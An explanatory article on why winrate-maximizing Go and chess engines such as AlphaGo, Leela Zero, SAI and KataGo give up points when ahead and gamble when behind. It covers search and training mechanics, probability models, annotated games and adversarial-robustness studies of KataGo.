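# Game engines that maximize the chance of winning: slack moves when ahead, desperate moves when behind, and the repairs

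## How a Go or chess engine chooses its moves, and what it is rewarded for

Go and chess engines choose a move by looking ahead from the current position and estimating who will win from the positions they reach. Since AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional player in October 2015, the strongest Go engines have learned to make that estimate from finished games. AlphaGo and the DeepMind programs that followed it learned only from whether each game was won or lost, not from the margin, which is the difference in points between the players at the end. KataGo, a later engine by the programmer David Wu, gives the margin a small weight. In machine learning, the number a program learns to maximize is called its reward, and a reward of +1 for a win and -1 for a loss is an outcome-only reward.

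An engine rewarded only for the game's outcome chooses moves to maximize its estimated chance of winning, called its win probability or winrate. Such engines are extremely strong, but some of their moves look odd to human players. They may play slack moves when safely ahead, giving away points they could have kept, and desperate moves when behind, which work only if the opponent makes a gross mistake. Programmers have tried several repairs, including shifting the winning threshold inside the engine's search and adding a small reward for points.

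### Points, komi and handicap

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A footnote in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the paper on Wu's engine KataGo, describes the scoring that engines use. Each player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end, White gets extra points for moving second (the komi, typically 7.5), and the higher total wins.

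A game of Go under these rules has exactly two results, because the half point in the komi rules out ties. If every intersection has an owner at the end and Black holds 184 to White's 177, White adds the komi of 7.5 and wins by half a point, 184.5 to 184. If Black had one more of White's intersections, Black would win 185 to 183.5. If Black took another 24 from White, the score would be 209 to 159.5, but the game would still count as one win.

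Handicap is help for the weaker player, usually extra black stones on the board before play starts. In 2016 Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that AlphaGo won 77%, 86% and 99% of its games against Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi, three of the best Go programs of the time, while giving each of them four stones. Standard handicap games drop the komi, but DeepMind kept it because it had trained AlphaGo's evaluation only for a komi of 7.5, so the evaluation could not estimate who would win at a different komi, such as 20.

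A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and having extra pieces at checkmate doesn't make a win worth more. Draws are common between strong players, and many experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to one. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by a single method, played 100 games of chess against the leading engine Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. For training, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, coded a loss as -1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. A draw is therefore exactly halfway between a loss and a win, as in tournaments, where it earns half a point.

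### One move, from proposal to play

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves to the edge of the tree, evaluates the position there, and uses that evaluation to update the estimates for the moves that led to it.

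A neural network proposes moves by assigning a probability to each legal move in a position. These probabilities are called the policy prior. AlphaGo's policy network learned them from about 30 million positions in human games on KGS, an online Go server, and it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind also had a stronger policy network, improved through self-play (games the program plays against itself), but AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker one. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had narrowed onto a single best move.

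At each position s on the way down the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached after move a, on a scale from -1 (a certain loss for the player choosing the move) to +1 (a certain win).
- P(s, a) is the policy prior of move a.
- N(s, a) is the number of earlier simulations that chose a in s, its visit count. Σ N(s, b) adds up the visit counts of all the moves b available in s.
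- c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. DeepMind set it to 5 in AlphaGo, Wu to 1.1 in KataGo.

The term after the plus sign is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits increase. In an invented example, c is 1.1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.05, 4 visits and an average of 0.52. The formula gives A about 0.58 and B 0.63, so the next simulation tries B. If that simulation ends in a bad position, worth -0.30, B's average falls to about 0.36 and its total to 0.45, and the search goes back to A. The search therefore tries a move with a low prior occasionally, but continues with it only if its Q is high enough.

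Wu points out that if all the evaluations are the same, this formula gives each move visits roughly in proportion to its prior. This matters a good deal for slack moves, because when Q does not distinguish two moves, the choice between them depends on the prior.

At the edge of its search tree, the engine must evaluate positions that may be a hundred moves from the end of the game. Chess programmers used to write the evaluation rules by hand, with weights for factors such as material and king safety. Nobody found rules that worked for Go, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, attributes to the game's subtlety. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs relied on rollouts, which are fast, partly random games played from the position to the end. The earliest of these programs averaged the points, and later ones counted wins. AlphaGo's rollout policy matched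 the expert move only 24% of the time, but it picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network.

AlphaGo added a value network, a neural network that estimates the expected result directly from a position. It averaged this estimate with the result of one rollout. This version won at least 95% of its games against versions of AlphaGo that used only the value network or only rollouts. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, dropped rollouts and used a single network for both the policy prior and the value.

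The evaluation then goes back up the path the simulation took. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average over all the simulations through it, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. Stockfish, as it stood in 2017, instead used a minimax search, which assumes the best reply by each side at every step and passes a single evaluation up to the top. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large tree, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the top. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero did not lose a game to Stockfish.

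Because Q is an average, it includes the weak replies that the search tried for the opponent before it settled on the strong ones. Their share shrinks toward zero as more simulations go to the strong replies, but a real search stops after a few seconds or minutes, so they still affect Q.

When the time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which is usually also the move with the highest Q. The visit count is the safer guide, since a barely explored move can have a high average because of one or two lucky evaluations. If the most-visited move doesn't have the highest Q, AlphaGo searches for longer. After moving, it keeps the part of the tree below that move and starts the next search from there.

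### Where the margin drops out

The networks in all three DeepMind systems learned to evaluate positions by training on who won self-play games. AlphaGo's reward was zero at every move before the last, and at the end the winner received an outcome z of +1 and the loser -1. DeepMind used z to improve the self-play policy network, making moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. It then trained the value network to predict z from the position.

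In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged these steps for AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games. Training adjusts its network to reduce (z - v)², where v is the network's predicted value, and to bring its policy prior closer to the search's visit counts. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaZero followed in December 2017, with the same training target and the added 0 for draws.

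When a self-play game of Go runs to a count, the program subtracts White's total, including komi, from Black's. It stores only the sign of the difference, as +1 or -1, and discards the margin. AlphaGo's rollouts also reduce the final score to a win or a loss before returning anything to the tree. One of AlphaGo Zero's published self-play games, from the seventieth hour of training, was a half-point win for White. The label on its positions is the same as if White had captured half the board.

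All positions in a game also share one label, so a move that threw away ten points in a game its player won is labeled +1 in training, like the good moves around it. The shared label led AlphaGo's value network to memorize outcomes when DeepMind first trained it on complete games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind avoided the memorization by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each. Wu describes the training signal as "only one noisy binary result per entire game" and notes that it is a function of finer quantities, the final score difference and the owner of each intersection. KataGo learns to predict those too, and it departs from DeepMind's target by giving the expected margin a small weight when it chooses moves.

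In Go, the value v converts directly into a winrate. It equals 2p - 1, where p is the probability of winning, so a value of 0.8 means a 90% chance of winning. In chess, v is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, and because games can be drawn, the same value can correspond to different winrates. A value of 0.2 can mean 60% wins and 40% losses, or 20% wins and 80% draws.

DeepMind has retired AlphaGo from competition. As of late 2026, the strongest Go engine that anyone can download is KataGo, which volunteers still train and which had its latest release in August. The leading chess engine is Stockfish, which now evaluates positions with its own neural network.

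### Resignation

Engines resign when their evaluation of the game falls low enough. AlphaGo resigned when the best Q among its available moves fell below -0.8, a 10% chance of winning by the conversion above. AlphaZero's threshold in its matches was 5%, and Wu used 2% when he tested KataGo against other engines. Stockfish, which measured its evaluations in hundredths of a pawn, resigned in the AlphaZero match after ten consecutive moves at -900, about a queen down.

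Resigning hopeless games during training saves computing time, but if an engine resigns a game it would have won, the training data records a loss that should have been a win. To limit these errors, Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero play a tenth of its self-play games to the end without resigning, measured how often the side that would have resigned went on to win, and set the resignation threshold to keep that share below 5%.

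A game that ends in resignation has no final count, and so no winning margin. In its formal match against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, AlphaGo won the first game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation. The resignation threshold also limits how much of an engine's play in lost positions its opponents see. AlphaGo could play desperate moves only while it estimated its chance of winning at above 10%.

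## Why maximizing the chance of winning means avoiding risk when ahead and seeking it when behind

An ice hockey team that trails by one goal in the last minutes often swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. This leaves the net empty, and on average the team loses by more. But a two-goal defeat is no worse than a one-goal defeat, and a single goal would tie the game. The leading team is already likely to win and gains little from another goal, so its players stay back and protect the lead.

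A Go engine that maximizes its winrate faces the same trade-off. A safe small win is better for it than a risky large one, and a slim chance of winning is better than a certain narrow loss. We can use probability theory to calculate how many points the trade-off is worth.

### The margin as a bell curve

Suppose the final margin after a move follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the player's expected margin, including komi, so the player is ahead when m is positive. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the mean. It is small in a quiet position with settled borders and large in a fight where a big group of stones may live or die.

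The player wins if the margin ends above zero. Zero lies m/s standard deviations below the mean, so

P(win) = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Only the ratio of m to s affects the result. A lead of 4 points with a standard deviation of 4 gives the same winrate as a lead of 12 points with a standard deviation of 12.

To find the effect of risk alone, keep m fixed and change s. The derivative is

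∂P/∂s = -(m/s²) · φ(m/s)

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. Both φ(m/s) and s² are always positive, so the sign of the derivative depends only on m. If m is positive, the derivative is negative, and more uncertainty lowers the winrate. If m is negative, the derivative is positive, and more uncertainty raises it. At m = 0 the winrate is 50% whatever the value of s.

Here are two invented choices, one for a player who is ahead and one for a player who is behind:

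| Position | Move | m | s | m/s | P(win) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Solid | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 84% |
| Ahead | Greedy | 6 | 12 | 0.50 | 69% |
| Behind | Solid | -6 | 4 | -1.50 | 7% |
| Behind | Gamble | -10 | 12 | -0.83 | 20% |

When the player is ahead, the greedy move has an expected margin two points higher than the solid move's, but its chance of winning is 15 percentage points lower. To win as often as the solid move, it would need an expected margin of 12 points instead of 6. When the player is behind, the gamble lowers the expected margin by four points but triples the chance of winning. Even if it lost by 18 points on average, it would win at least as often as the solid move. A player who maximized the expected margin would choose the greedy move when ahead and the solid move when behind.

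The same formula shows how many points a player should sacrifice for safety. Raising the expected margin m by one point raises the winrate by about φ(m/s)/s, and raising the standard deviation s by one point lowers it by about m/s times as much. A player with a lead of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 should therefore sacrifice at most about one point of expected margin to lower the standard deviation by one, and a player with a lead of 8 and the same standard deviation should sacrifice at most about two.

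A given percentage change in s affects the winrate most when m/s is near 1 or -1, which corresponds to winrates of 84% and 16%. At 84%, increasing s by 10% lowers the leader's winrate by a little over two percentage points. At 99.9%, the same increase lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points. Winrate estimates go flat in won positions because neither risk nor extra points change the winrate much when the lead is very large.

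The normal curve is a simplification, but Go engines use similar ones. SAI, for example, models the winrate as an S-shaped curve with two parameters, one of which works as the expected final margin.

David Wu gave an example of the trailing case in a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. In his example, an engine plays itself 100 times from some position and loses by 20 points on average, with a few narrow wins and many heavy losses. Another move would lead to a stable endgame and a loss of about 4 points, give or take 1. The engine avoids that move because it would lose every time, and gives up 16 points of average margin for a complicated game that it sometimes wins. If "a few" means 5 wins in 100, the standard deviation of the complicated game's final margin is about 12 points under the normal model.

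In the thread, Wu was concerned with the score that KataGo displayed to its users. The player in his example is behind by about 4 points, since with 4 more points the stable move would win half the time. The average result of -20 combines that deficit with the points lost by gambling on a win, so Wu decided to replace the displayed average with a different estimate. In the model, m likewise describes a move together with the play that follows it, and a losing engine's later gambles lower m.

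Real margins also cluster more than a bell curve does, because a single fight can swing the score by 40 points, and the standard deviation can then mislead. Suppose a leader's move wins by 2 points 95% of the time and by 42 points the other 5%. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation almost 9, so the normal formula gives a winrate of about 68%, but the player wins every game. With the signs reversed, the trailing player has the same variance and no chance of winning. The winrate depends on how much probability lies on each side of zero, so variance helps a trailing player only if some of the possible outcomes are wins, and it hurts a leader only if some are losses.

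### Go has no dice

Go has no randomness or hidden information, and ties are impossible, so in any position one of the two players can force a win. Under perfect play, every position therefore has a winrate of either 0 or 1, and s is zero, which leaves no risk for the leader to avoid or the trailing player to seek.

Under perfect play, maximizing points would not conflict with maximizing wins. Every position has a best margin that a player can guarantee, and if that margin is positive, securing it wins the game. So if the bell-curve model describes anything in Go, it must describe something other than the rules.

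It describes the players' ignorance. Chess has the same structure, with a draw as a third possible result, and lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) point out that nobody knows the result of perfect play because the tree of continuations is far too big.

Programs that look perfect may still make many mistakes. Awari is an African board game, much smaller than Go, in which players sow and capture seeds. Researchers built a database of perfect play for it and used this to check two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, that people had thought almost perfect. According to *Analysing KataGo* (2024), the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. Nobody has a comparable database for full-size Go.

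The result of a Go position under perfect play is fixed, like the order of cards in a shuffled deck, but a player who cannot calculate it has to bet on it. The top card of the deck is either an ace or not, yet a player who hasn't seen it should still bet as if the chance of an ace were 4 in 52, because that is how often such a bet wins.

Training a value network produces this kind of bet. Take 100 positions so similar that the network gives them all the same value, and suppose that the player to move won 84 of the games and lost 16. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1, the value with the smallest total squared error is the average result, (84 - 16)/100 = 0.68, which converts to a winrate of 84%. Each position may be a forced win or a forced loss, but the 84% describes how often the player wins positions that look like these.

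Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) formalized this idea in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, a revision of their study *Leela Zero Score*. The paper replaces the complexity of a game like Go with randomness in the environment, and studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole position. It shows that a policy that is optimal for the outcome has a different preference for uncertainty when it is winning than when it is losing. When losing, the policy chooses actions that increase the variance of the score. The sign change in the normal model is a simple case of the same effect.

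The result applies to games with chance, and Go has none. Pasqualini and colleagues hypothesize that a deterministic game behaves like a random one when players only approximate the best moves, with the uncertainty of the position acting as the variance. They report support from a test with an AlphaZero-like program and a human expert. Such a test can show that the pattern appears in real play, but not that ignorance and chance are interchangeable in every position. The hypothesis also fits the opposite failure, in which an engine that the same group trained to maximize points sometimes lost balanced games by pressing for a larger win.

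The uncertainty of a Go position depends on who is playing, unlike the odds of a die, which are the same for everyone who throws it. A longer search can show that a doubtful group is dead, which shrinks s and moves the winrate toward 0 or 1. Near the end of the game, a strong engine can often calculate every remaining sequence, so s is effectively zero even though an amateur would still find the position hard.

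An engine trained by self-play also learns to estimate its odds from games against itself. A member of the forum where Wu posted his example warned that such an engine complicates a game differently from a human, because it rates its own invasions, and so its opponent's, as more likely to succeed. *Analysing KataGo* cites work by Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. These programs won more than 99% of their games against KataGo without search and more than 97% when it had some search. The 84% in the earlier example is a good guide only when the players make roughly the same mistakes as those in the training games.

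A search that counts wins can play worse than one that counts points when its estimates are poor. In the board game Carcassonne, players draw tiles at random and build a map for points. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a tree search for the game, each limited to 400 simulations. One used win, draw or loss as the reward and the other used the difference in points. The points version won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first.

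The likely reason is that, with so few simulations, a difference in points gives more information about a position than a win or loss does. Maximizing the estimated winrate is a poor way to win if the search cannot estimate it well. The normal model assumes that the player knows m and s, and the gain from trading points for safety depends on how well it knows them.

### Concessions that buy something, and concessions that don't

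In a 2016 passage quoted by the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, the journal *Nature* said that AlphaGo tended to lose material because it aimed "to maximise its probability of reaching winning positions". This explains why an engine would give up points for safety, but not why it would give up points when its chance of winning stays the same. In that case, maximizing the chance of winning gives no reason either to choose the move or to avoid it.

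When a player who is ahead gives up points, the concession is purposeful if it makes a loss less likely than a move that keeps the points would. For example, a leader may answer an invasion in the simplest way and let the opponent live in a corner, because trying to kill the invading stones could endanger a large group. In the table above, the solid move gives up two points of expected margin and gains 15 percentage points of winrate.

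Conceding points gains nothing if the move that keeps them is just as safe. Suppose a player leads by 2.5 points, has calculated the rest of the game, and can either take one more point or leave it to the opponent. The player is certain to win by 3.5 points after taking it or by 1.5 after leaving it, so leaving it does not make the win any safer.

Giving away points for nothing lowers the winrate much less in a won game than in a close one. With a lead of 4 points and a standard deviation of 4, giving away two points lowers the winrate from 84% to 69%, so an engine with good estimates will not do it. With a lead of 20 points and the same standard deviation, giving away one point lowers the winrate by less than one in a million. The error in the engine's estimate is far larger than that, so it cannot reliably tell a move that gives away the point from one that keeps it.

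A post in another forum thread, *On the accuracy of winrates*, makes a similar point about noise. If repeated searches of a position with 10,000 simulations give winrates that deviate from their average by 2.1 percentage points, a difference of 1.4 points between two moves means little. The post adds that estimates can agree with one another and still be wrong. A slightly higher winrate for the slack move is therefore weak evidence that the move was safer. A better check is to search both moves for much longer, or to examine what could go wrong after the move that keeps the points.

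When a player is behind, a complicating move is sound if it raises the chance of winning against an opponent who replies competently. Such a move may start a fight in which the correct replies are hard to find, or invade where the opponent will probably, but not certainly, kill the stones. By this standard, Wu's engine was right to choose a complicated game over a sure loss by 4 points, even though it lost most of its games by far more.

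An easily refuted threat lowers the trailing player's chance of winning against a strong opponent. The trailing player in the table has an expected loss of 6 points and a 7% chance of winning by solid play. This player could make a threat that wins the game if the opponent overlooks it but loses two points if the opponent answers. An answer would raise the expected loss to 8 points and cut the chance of winning to about 2%. The threat therefore helps only if the opponent overlooks it more than about one time in 22. A beginner might do that, but a professional would answer an obvious threat almost every time.

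When a player is so far behind that solid play almost never wins, even a threat with one obvious answer can look like the better choice. With an expected loss of 20 points and a standard deviation of 4, the normal model gives solid play a winrate of about 3 in 10 million, so the threat would be better on paper if the opponent overlooked it once in 10,000 games. But the threat should be compared with the best alternative, which is rarely solid play. A fight that demands ten accurate replies gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake. The threat can also spoil that fight, because the opponent's answer often strengthens the stones that the trailing player would need to attack.

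## Point-losing moves when ahead

Engines that are ahead sometimes give up points without making the win any safer. These slack moves come from the shape of the curve relating winrate to lead, and from how the search picks a move where that curve is flat.

### Two points at different leads

For SAI's S-shaped winrate curve, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, use a sigmoid:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b · lead))

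The lead is the margin the engine expects at the end of the game, including komi, and b sets how steep the curve is. A steep curve means that the final margin will probably be close to the expected one. Take b = 0.5, an invented value for a position with plenty still to play for. Giving away two points then has these costs:

| Lead | Winrate | Winrate with two points fewer | Cost in percentage points |
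|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 10.7 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 99.988% | 0.008 |

Losing the same two points lowers the chance of winning about 3,000 times as much in a level game as at a lead of 20. The ratio is even larger under the bell-curve model because it predicts fewer upsets at big leads.

The slope of the sigmoid is b · p · (1 - p), where p is the winrate, so it shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the "vanishing gradient" in neural network training, where the signal for improving the network becomes too faint to use. They argue that the winrate cannot separate the best moves from inferior ones when it is very high or very low.

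A value network would have to learn from game results that a 20-point lead is safer than an 18-point lead. In 100,000 games from each lead, the leader would lose about 5 from 20 points and about 12 from 18, a difference of seven or eight games. If the network overrates the position after a slack move that cuts the lead to 18 by a hundredth of a percentage point, it gives the slack move the higher value.

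### When the values are equal, the prior decides

The search adds an exploration bonus of c · P · √(Σ N) / (1 + N) to each move's Q, where P is the move's prior and N is its visit count. If every move has the same Q, the search chooses the move with the largest P / (1 + N), because c · √(Σ N) is the same for all moves. Each visit lowers that ratio for the visited move, until another move has a higher one. Over many simulations the ratios even out, so 1 + N becomes proportional to P. A move with four times the prior of another gets about four times the visits, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

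Suppose there are only two moves to consider. One keeps two points and has a prior of 0.2. The other gives them up and has a prior of 0.8, perhaps because it is a simple, common shape. Let c be 1.1, as in KataGo, and let the search have the exactly correct value for both moves, using the sigmoid above. After 1,600 simulations, the visits are:

| Lead if the points are kept | Visits to the move that keeps them | Visits to the slack move |
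|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,526 | 74 |
| 10 | 635 | 965 |
| 20 | 321 | 1,279 |

In a level game, the search overrides the prior almost completely. At a lead of ten, the engine plays the slack move even though it correctly rates that move as worse. A longer search would fix this, because the bonus shrinks as visits add up, and the better move would overtake the slack one after about 3,400 simulations. At a lead of 20, that would take about 72 million simulations. The visit counts at that lead are within two of a split that follows the prior exactly, so the reward has no practical influence on the move.

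AlphaGo searches for longer when its most-visited move does not have the highest estimated value (Q). This rule could prevent the two-point loss at a lead of ten points, but would hardly help at a lead of 20, where the value estimates would have to be accurate to better than one part in 10,000.

Self-play training doesn't correct the habit either. AlphaGo Zero's network learns its prior from the search's visit counts, so it learns nothing new from visits that follow the prior. Its preferences in won positions, whether they arose by chance or carried over from closer games, tend to persist.

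An engine that ignores points when choosing among winning moves will sometimes play the one worth the most points and sometimes a smaller one. It can never do better than the largest move, so its lead tends to shrink unless the opponent also loses points.

The lead stops shrinking just above zero, because b rises as the game nears its end. Morandin and colleagues' networks learned values above 5 for nearly finished positions on a 7 × 7 board. With b = 5, falling from a lead of 2.5 points to 1.5 lowers the winrate by 0.05 percentage points, from 1.5 to 0.5 by 7.5, and from 0.5 to -0.5 by 85. Once the engine has calculated every remaining sequence, the winrate curve is a step, and a half-point win is as certain as any other. We should therefore expect an engine like AlphaGo to win many counted games by half a point.

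### AlphaGo with a lead

On 23 May 2017, at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo played the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, and won by half a point as White after 289 moves. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) notes that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol the year before gave no information about its winning margins, since every game ended in resignation.

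At the press conference, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis attributed the narrow result to AlphaGo's objective, which leads it to take "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". He also called the game "so close", according to DeepMind's press release *Day 1* (2017).

Other observers did not think the game was close. Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*, reports that the commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the highest rank), thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, tweeted that Ke never seemed to have a real chance. If they were right, the half-point margin is weak evidence of how near Ke came to winning.

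Hassabis's explanation does not show that AlphaGo's concessions in this game reduced its risk, and at least two of its endgame moves seem to have served no purpose. Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214, on page 252 of a book of annotated AlphaGo games, as suboptimal endgame play. The book is probably Törmänen's *Invisible* (2017), in which page 252 is in the part on the summit.

The moves 210 and 214 that Morandin and colleagues cite are most likely from AlphaGo's first game against Ke. In that game, AlphaGo played move 210 at A10 and move 214 at B8, both on the left side of the board, and move 214 came 75 moves before the end. The second and third games against Ke ended before move 210, at moves 155 and 209. A game between mixed pairs and a game against a team of five professionals lasted long enough, but both ended in resignation, and Morandin and colleagues cite the two moves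 alongside games that did not end that way.

In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a 2017 thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, Bill Spight, Novack and other members debated whether AlphaGo's odd endgame moves were mistakes. Spight's example was move 264 of the fifth game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had two small moves available that would each take a forcing move away from Lee, and it played the one worth 1 point rather than the one worth 1.25.

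Spight called this a misstep rather than a mistake, because AlphaGo won and may not have lost even a point by it. He suspected that the larger move was never worse than the smaller one, whatever the rest of the board looked like. If so, the smaller move could not have made the win any safer. He added that the same choice could have lost a different game.

By contrast, Spight described a strategy by the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp that does make a lead safer. The player answers any move that threatens more than the largest move elsewhere on the board is worth. This gives up the initiative but limits what the opponent can gain, barring mistakes and certain repeated captures. A leader who plays this way may well win by fewer points in exchange for that protection.

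AlphaGo's concessions in its earlier games are harder to classify. In the first game of the 2015 match against Fan Hui, Fan invaded at move 43 and AlphaGo let the invading stones connect to safety. A reviewer in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* considered this typical of its style, "not very aggressive as long as it's not behind", but thought that AlphaGo got little in return and that the game was still close in the endgame. A doubtful trade at move 43 of an undecided game differs from giving up a point when the win is certain.

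AlphaGo's games against itself show the shrinking lead more clearly. Redmond reviewed many of them in a YouTube series and often found the winner ahead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left, then winning by 0.5. He attributes this to the objective, which is to win, and says the win was certain by that stage anyway. The steep endgame curve predicts this pattern. The winners won despite their slack moves, but that is weak evidence that such moves are harmless, since a leader who gave away too much would be recorded as the loser.

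Because DeepMind never released AlphaGo, Morandin and colleagues measured this tendency in Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Playing White on a 9 × 9 board, Leela Zero won all 200 games against the weakest of their own networks. They randomly chose 20 of these games and mixed them with 20 wins by a version of SAI they had set to seek points. Two strong amateurs then examined all 40 games without knowing which engine had won.

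The amateurs found suboptimal moves by the winner in 9 of Leela Zero's 20 games and in 2 of SAI's, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). On average, Leela Zero won by 6.3 points and SAI by 16. The sample is small, the opponent was weak and amateurs can misjudge an engine's moves.

SAI showed the same behavior when its programmers set it to maximize only its winrate. In 2019 it played the strong Korean amateur Oh Chimin on a 9 × 9 board and won the first game by 2.5 points, with a komi of 7.5. According to SAI's own later evaluation, it began to play suboptimal moves at move 20. For the second game the organizers took two points of komi away from SAI, and it was ahead by about 4.5 points when Oh resigned. The handicap should have made the margin smaller, so SAI could probably have won the first game by more. Two games aren't enough to confirm this, since Oh also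 played differently in each.

### Points as a reserve

If the engine's estimate is right, a slack move doesn't reduce the reward, because the engine still wins. People who use the engine to learn the endgame have reason to complain, but the engine was built for a different purpose.

The points an engine gives up when ahead can matter if its estimate of its winning chances is wrong. Robert Jasiek, another member of the forum, argued that AlphaGo should play the endgame perfectly whenever it can, because its reading has flaws and the extra points would help when one of them leads to a mistake. His example was AlphaGo's move 79 in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, the only game Lee won. This is a poor example because move 79 came long before the endgame, so better endgame play could not yet have gained any extra points.

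Zen, a Japanese Go program, is a better example. In a World Go Championship game against the professional Park Junghwan, it was ahead by about the value of komi, according to Kim Jiseok, another professional. Zen then gave up part of its lead, and near the end it lost more points by misjudging some dead stones at the top of the board. A forum member who described the game also blamed confusion over komi and the difference between Chinese and Japanese rules. Zen lost the game, but might have won with a few more points.

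Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector, acknowledged in the same thread that engines make mistakes of this kind. He compared a value network's output to the chance of winning if both sides played "weird drunk mid-dan-level blitz", that is, fast, erratic games between fairly strong amateurs. An engine that relies on such an estimate gives up points without having calculated that it can still win without them. According to Wu, Zen and other programs lost games this way when they were still at amateur strength, because they overestimated their position in one part of the board and gave away points elsewhere until that misjudgment decided the game.

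Wu nevertheless thought that programmers were right to leave the slack moves alone. He argued that giving up points loses a game only when the engine has also misjudged the position, since otherwise it would have tried to keep them. Correcting the misjudgment prevents the same losses, and Wu considered this far easier in practice than changing how the engine plays when ahead. Maximizing the expected margin instead had made programs much weaker. Mike Novack defended playing for points as a method for people, who cannot calculate a winrate and so do well to use the margin as a guide.

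The value of a reserve depends on the size of the errors. If a leader would win by 8 points with good endgame play but slack moves have reduced this to 1, the slack moves change the result only when the leader overlooks a loss of between 1 and 8 points. With either lead, it would still win after a smaller loss and would lose the game after a larger one. Zen's misjudged stones may have been an error of about this size. A reserve is almost useless to an engine that never slips by a few points but occasionally loses half the board.

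KataGo can make very large errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacking program that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. Even with 10 million simulations a move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games against this program.

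KataGo's estimate of its own winrate stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Under the scoring rules engines use, each captured stone changes the margin by two points, because one side loses an intersection and the other gains it. Capturing a ring of 30 stones therefore changes the margin by 60 points, before counting the territory around it.

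One experiment comes close to testing whether a very large lead protects an engine. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the attack from the attacking program's games and used it without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the online server KGS. He won more than 90% of his games, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with that handicap would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. KataGo gives some weight to points when it chooses its moves, but this did not protect it.

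Correcting the misjudgment instead, as Wu advises, has proved hard for this kind of error. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a 2023 network that used only 32 simulations a move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against that network, even when the network used 4,096 simulations a move.

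Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the defense again on a network from May 2024, which had received much more of this training. A new attacker that aimed for a larger ring won 56% of its games against this network at 65,536 simulations a move. The team also alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds, and the final attacker won 42% of its games at the same number of simulations. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, did not remove the weakness either.

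The errors that better evaluation can remove are mostly small ones that a reserve would also have covered, and neither remedy has eliminated the large ones. This supports Wu's view that programmers should spend little time on slack moves, but not his expectation that the misjudgments would be easy to fix.

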